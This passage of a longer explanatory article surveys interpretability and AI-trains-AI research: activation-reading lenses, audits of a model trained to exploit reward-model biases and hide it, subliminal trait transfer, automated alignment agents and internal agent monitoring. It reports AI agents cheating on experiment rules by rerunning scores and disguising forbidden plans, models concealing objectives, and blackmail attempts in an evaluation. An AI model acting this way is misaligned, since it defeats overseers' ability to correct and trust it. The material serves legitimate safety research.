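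Much of the model's processing doesn't depend on the expressible part. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in that part. The model then called the language French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence.

In another test, the model had to continue a text whose lines all had roughly the same width. It broke its lines in the right places, but no line length appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked the model for the length, numbers appeared, and changing them changed its answer. Making the same change while the model was continuing the text had no effect on where it broke lines.

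Asking a model about its internal sub-optimizers may be worthwhile, because the question can bring information into the reportable part of the model that wasn't there before. But the report and the process can rely on different copies of the information, so a model could sincerely report one objective while a well-practised process inside it kept optimizing for another. The researchers note that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the part of the model they can read.

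A model may also leave out something that the lens shows. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of options that people reasonably disagree about, then started its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option the researchers had written in.

### Translating activations into text

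The Jacobian lens gives single words, which are often too little to describe an objective. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to write whole paragraphs about activations. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and describes it in text. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. The researchers train both to make the recovered activation $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to the original $h$, and measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

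$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6–0.8.

This avoids one cause of the problem that Christiano and colleagues described. The main training doesn't reward the verbalizer for text that people find convincing, so predicting their beliefs doesn't increase its reward. Some influence remains because the researchers first trained it on another model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking. Without that step, some early runs produced garbled text that still allowed good reconstructions.

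The score also doesn't measure whether the verbalizer's text is true. The researchers checked its statements about the passage the model was reading. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed roughly constant during training. For example, when the model read a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several positions. Claims about what the model intends are harder to check because there is no passage to compare them with.

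A high score also doesn't guarantee that the text mentions what matters most. If the part of a concept that controls reports can hold just 6–7% of its variance, an explanation that misses 20–40% of the variance could easily leave out a sub-optimizer's objective.

The researchers had some success detecting beliefs that models don't express. They studied whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They couldn't know what it really believed, but they knew which transcripts came from tests. For each transcript, they translated the activations at 50 random positions and checked whether any translation mentioned a test. They found a mention in 4% of ordinary coding sessions, which was two sessions, both about designing tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they found one in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. The rate also tended to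 fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

On an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, however, the method found suspicion less often than the model openly stated it, partly because checking only 50 positions can easily miss a short remark in a long answer. The paper therefore uses the rates only for comparisons. It also raises the concern that some information can't be put into words. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model may be unable to describe it either.

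### Audits of a model with a hidden objective

A more demanding test is to give a model a secret aim and see whether an investigator can find it. Marks and colleagues built such a model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

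The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded if it found the underlying cause, which was that the model knew about the biases and was exploiting them. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing any of the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read the translated activations, which linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. The autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of individual quirks that agents found, but it helped them connect the quirks to a common cause.

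The success depended on which layer the autoencoder read and which data the agents could search. References to reward models appeared in the output of an autoencoder that read a layer just before the middle of the network, but not in the output of one that read a layer two-thirds of the way through. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study, also did well without the autoencoder. Agents with access to all the data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages. Developers who audit a real model won't know in advance which layer or which data to examine.

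The Jacobian lens also showed signs of the hidden objective. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when the prompt was an unrelated question such as 17 times 23. Neither appeared for a comparison model without that objective.

A second example shows why such words need careful interpretation. Researchers trained a model on documents about cheating in programming tasks, then rewarded it in an environment where it learned to cheat. When the model was given ordinary programming prompts, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly". But many of these words already appeared after the training on documents, before the model had received any rewards, so they may partly reflect what it had read about and not only what it was trying to do.

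Test models of this kind may also be unusually easy to interpret. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or loving cats. It ran each model and its original version on random web text and averaged the differences in their activations over the first five tokens (words or parts of words). These differences revealed the subject of the training even though the web text was unrelated to it. An AI agent given these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

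The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data, so they probably came from the training being so narrow. Success with such models is therefore weaker evidence about objectives that arise during broad training. It is unclear how far this applies to the model with the Oxford study, since its invented documents were only part of a larger body of text.

For some sub-optimizers, though, the weakness of these test models would be an advantage. If a model creates a subagent by fine-tuning an existing network on a narrow task, developers can compare the network before and after. They can't do this with a planner trained from scratch or with a search process that gradually formed inside the model.

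In all of these audits, the researchers had given the secret aim to the model as a whole, and no sub-optimizer was involved. An auditor looking for a misaligned sub-optimizer would also have to establish which process has the aim. The word "shortages" in the grocery model's activations might refer to the model's own objective, its planner's objective, or the subject of the task.

### Why evidence from inside a model needs support from behaviour

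Suppose a reading of the planner's activations suggests that it intends to remove flour from the catalogue, but it has never done so. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, argues that such evidence is unlikely to persuade people to take expensive action. Redwood imagines a reporter that warns of terrible consequences from an action that looks harmless. If people still can't see how the harm would happen after hearing an explanation, they probably won't withdraw a valuable system, even if the method behind the warning has strong theoretical and experimental support.

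This claim is about how people respond, not whether the reading is true, but the error rates above give people good reason to be cautious. Redwood accepts that readings can be convincing if they also predict what a model does. Developers could let the planner remove products in a simulated shop and see whether it does. If it removes flour from the simulated catalogue, they would have evidence that doesn't depend on the translation of its activations.

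In one of the experiments on verbalizable representations, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 read a blackmail scenario. The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the concepts connected with being in a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They had used evidence from inside the model to produce behaviour that anyone can understand, but they had altered the model to get it, so people may disagree about what the unaltered model would do. Redwood warns that with enough effort one might be able to make any model look misaligned.

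Evidence can be useful even if it doesn't convince everyone. Developers who trust it can use it to test possible repairs or to restrict what a planner is allowed to do. Redwood considers training models against a detector that is robust enough. A reader objected that this would probably teach models to hide their misalignment from the detector.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly aims to explain particular incidents rather than prove that a model is aligned, because it considers its methods good at producing insights but not very complete or precise. For example, it might try to determine whether a model that introduced a security flaw was scheming or confused. In the grocery model, these methods might explain why the planner removed flour last Tuesday, but they can't yet support a report that the model contains no misaligned sub-optimizer.

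## Experiments and company reports on models that train or repair other models

Researchers can learn something about a model as a creator by letting it train another model and measuring how that model turns out, without having to read the creator's intentions from its activations. Such experiments have examined both what a model passes on unintentionally and what it can repair on purpose.

### A preference that passes through numbers

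In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on data the teacher generated, even though the data have no obvious connection to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original procedure. They told the teacher that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the rest. The student never saw the instruction about cats. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, and collected 100 answers to each.

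In the same experiment with wolves, the open model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards.

The effect was fragile, however. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000. A love of cats passed on best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. The effect also depended on the opening instruction. With the model named as ChatGPT in both training and testing, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers at rank 8, compared with 0.9% when the test used Qwen's default introduction instead.

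Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree about the role of LoRA, because they also found the effect with full fine-tuning. They used Pythia-160M, a small model without chat training, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. The strength of the effect in the large models that companies deploy remains uncertain.

### The role of a shared starting point

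Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem as an explanation. It applies when teacher and student start from the same weights, and a simple version for squared error shows how it works. Suppose both start at $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes a small step $\varepsilon d$ in the direction $d$ that most quickly lowers some loss, such as one that rewards a love of owls. The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on some unrelated inputs. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs on those inputs change with the weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J d$, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the student by

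$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\, J^{\top} J d, \quad \text{and} \quad d \cdot \Delta\theta \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\, \lVert J d \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The second expression measures how far the student moves in the teacher's direction, and it can't be negative. So, to a first approximation, imitating the teacher on any inputs either brings the student closer to loving owls or leaves it where it was. But the result covers only small steps and doesn't establish how large the effect will be. It also gives no guarantee for a student that starts from different weights, because the gap between the two models' outputs then mostly reflects differences unrelated to owls.

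*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a less formal explanation. A teacher model's preference for owls changes the numbers it generates in an essentially arbitrary way, so a student trained on those numbers can pick up the preference only if its internal structure links owls to numbers in the same way as the teacher's.

Experiments with unrelated models have produced conflicting results. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from an OLMo model, and OLMo on numbers from Qwen, and concluded that no transfer occurred. For example, the rate at which Qwen chose tigers fell from 8.4% to 2.6%. Tang and colleagues tested far more combinations and found transfer between different models, though it was usually much weaker.

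| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither (same size and design) | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

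The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal, compared with a student of an unbiased teacher. A shared start therefore helps a lot but isn't strictly necessary. One student in the fourth row even gained 61 points.

Whether the student and teacher come from the same model matters less in on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next word. In experiments with this method, students from the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers increasingly use on-policy distillation in the later stages of training.

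### Help and hazard for a model with a successor

Subliminal learning could help a model pass its objective to its successor. In the earlier arguments, the model had to find its objective in its own weights or express it as a reward, and it might be unable to do either. Training the successor on the model's outputs may make both steps unnecessary. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with on-policy distillation, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, although it picked up little from any of them. A small creator can therefore influence a larger successor, at least on a minor preference.

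But the same process can pass on unwanted traits. A model may give its successor a flaw it doesn't know it has, and people who read the training data may find nothing to remove. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. These draws still produced 40–92% of the original effect in three Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. A creator might not have to write the data itself. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a related method that selects existing examples by how well they agree with a biased teacher.

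It is also unclear what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in these studies like the thing the student is tested on. If a student of an owl-loving teacher talks more about owls, it may have acquired the preference or only the concept. This difference is crucial for an objective, because a planner can be preoccupied with flour without wanting customers to have any. The student may also pick up a related trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures how much a teacher's trait, such as a liking for emerald, raises the probability of related answers.

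A creator can't predict what its student will prefer just by examining its own preferences. When Tang and colleagues implanted a preference in the teacher using documents written in the first person rather than the third, the teacher's preference was stronger but the student acquired less of it.

These results concern dispositions such as a favourite animal. No one has shown that the objective of an internal search passes on in the same way. The effect was strong because the models shared a starting point. A subagent fine-tuned from the grocery model's own weights would share one with it, but the grocery model's planner would not if it were a small network trained from scratch.

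### Models that repair known faults in other models

Deliberate repair is easier to evaluate when people have already defined the fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten such faults in small open models. Three involve being misled or manipulated: agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, complying with disguised harmful requests, and obeying instructions hidden in data. The others are power seeking, deception, claims that a source doesn't support, social bias, privacy violations, exploiting a proxy for the user's goal, and concealing uncertainty. The researchers chose measurable faults partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about research that only fallible human judgement can assess.

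For each fault, five Claude agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the target model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents could see one another's results and build on them.

Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. On each benchmark $b$, the score was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

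$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.85 closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which discourages methods that neglect one benchmark. For example, fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

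According to Anthropic, which supported the work through its fellowship programme, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The best method for each of the ten faults also improved the target model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. In nearly all cases, the repaired models did better in Petri, an auditing tool in which another AI invents scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour. Breadth seems to have been important, since the improvement didn't generalize when agents optimized for a single benchmark.

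The check for side effects was looser, rejecting a method only if the model clearly got worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The score for following instructions fell in all ten selected models. In five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points, which was still within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues say the check can rule out a collapse in ability but not a smaller loss.

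### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the ten faults, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on at least one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop a method. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to do so. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

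Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans submitted an idea once and couldn't improve it after seeing results. Claude's score was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. If 150 methods were all truly worth 50 points and each measurement had a typical error of 5 points, the best score would be about 63 on average.

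The size of Claude's advantage also depends heavily on whether one compares averages or best methods. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%. Yet Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The comparison therefore shows that agents can produce and test many promising methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the researchers, but not that they understand the faults better than people do.

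Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results. But the agents read the published literature either way, and mostly refined what they found there. Of their proposals for stopping a model from agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, 98% used one published technique, in which the model trains on those of its own answers that don't give in to the user.

### What these repairs leave untested

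In every case, people had named the fault and supplied a way to measure it. The grocery model would have no such measure for its planner's habit of delisting products. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare faults as a major limit of their approach, since the agents need a score to improve. The targets were also separate models that the agents could train and test at will, unlike a search process inside an agent's own activations.

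The agents also sometimes broke the rules of the experiment. A monitor running on Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these, the agent trained and scored the same method again in the hope of a luckier result. In others, it copied the format of a benchmark or described a forbidden plan in innocent terms. None of the methods that the study reported came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that later models may not. It is also unclear how far to trust the monitor, since it is built from the same model as the agents.

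Another agent design had success at this kind of task before Claude did. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced several known safety failures, including political bias, with little human involvement.

### Weaker models that train stronger ones

A creator may also have to correct a successor more capable than itself. OpenAI researchers began to study a related problem in 2023 under the name weak-to-strong generalization. They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people who one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The measure was again the fraction of a gap,

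$$\frac{P_{\text{weakly supervised}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{strong}} - P_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak supervisor's performance and $P_{\text{strong}}$ is that of the strong model when it learns from correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model could reach 90%, and it reaches 75% with weak supervision, it has recovered half the gap.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether language models could help to align themselves. The company had Claude agents look for better methods of weak supervision. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, but their method didn't carry over to production-scale models.

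Chen and colleagues later tried the more realistic arrangement, in which a model trains a slightly stronger one. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The two models score 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. Sonnet 5 could choose the training data but not the training method. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

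Sonnet 5's solution used only about 2,400 examples, mostly simple templates and public data. The result is impressive, but the early version had already received some training on alignment-related data. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing the Petri score directly, so the audit was no longer the independent check it had been in the main experiments. No one tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

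### How much of this work models already do

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It used a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

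By August, Claude led 26% of the measured work, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where a system would identify a problem, solve it and deploy the solution without people. Mint gives a starting share of less than 1% in February, while the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, in The Business Times, gives 1% in March.

Anthropic based these figures on internal records, including Slack messages, and had its own models make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. If the models tend to overrate or underrate AI contributions, the figures could be too high or too low, though a constant bias would affect the trend less. Outsiders have little other evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center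 for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

The figures show that models take part in building their successors on a large scale. Because people assign this work, the figures don't show whether Claude would choose to build a successor, which is the subject of Salib's argument. They also measure who does a task, not what goals the resulting model has.

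Anthropic also released some data on supervision. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform. An automatic monitor examined every action before the agent could carry it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that month. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, of which people saw around 50. Human review of code is already a bottleneck at the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

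A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad actions. It provides especially little information about training data, because each step in preparing a set of numbers might look harmless even if the numbers carried a preference to the next model.

### Rules for models that train or direct others

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says that when Claude works on AI development, it should shape other models only in ways that fit its instructions and the wider intentions of the people it works for. It shouldn't steer them towards its own views about training or try to preserve its own traits. The hopeful argument about enlisting a model depends on the model wanting its creations to share its objective, but under this rule Claude should give them the objective that its developers chose. These objectives are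 the same only if Claude is already aligned. Subliminal learning makes the rule hard to follow perfectly, since a model could pass on a trait without intending to or noticing.

Chen and colleagues set narrower rules that a monitor could enforce. Their agents were not allowed to train a target on their own behaviour or that of any leading model, to use benchmark data in any form, or to have a larger model generate data. The monitor read each program before it ran, and any later change to the code needed new approval. The first rule blocks the most direct route for subliminal learning, but the agents might still influence the target through their choice of existing data.

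There is less evidence about models that direct other models than about models that train them. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, found that teams of AI agents produced solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents. This is a reason not to assume that a team is as well aligned as its members.

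This can happen without any agent having a hidden aim. Suppose the grocery model assigns one subagent to list the products that cause most shortages and another to remove troublesome products from the catalogue, but doesn't include in either's instructions that customers still need flour. Both follow their instructions exactly, and the second removes flour. Inspecting the subagents' weights wouldn't reveal the fault, because the model left out the limit when it divided the task.

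To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to compare the instructions a model received with those it gave its subagents, and then with what the subagents did. Anthropic's count of blocked actions isn't based on that comparison, so it can include actions by subagents that broke a rule their creator passed on and by subagents that never received the rule, without separating the two.
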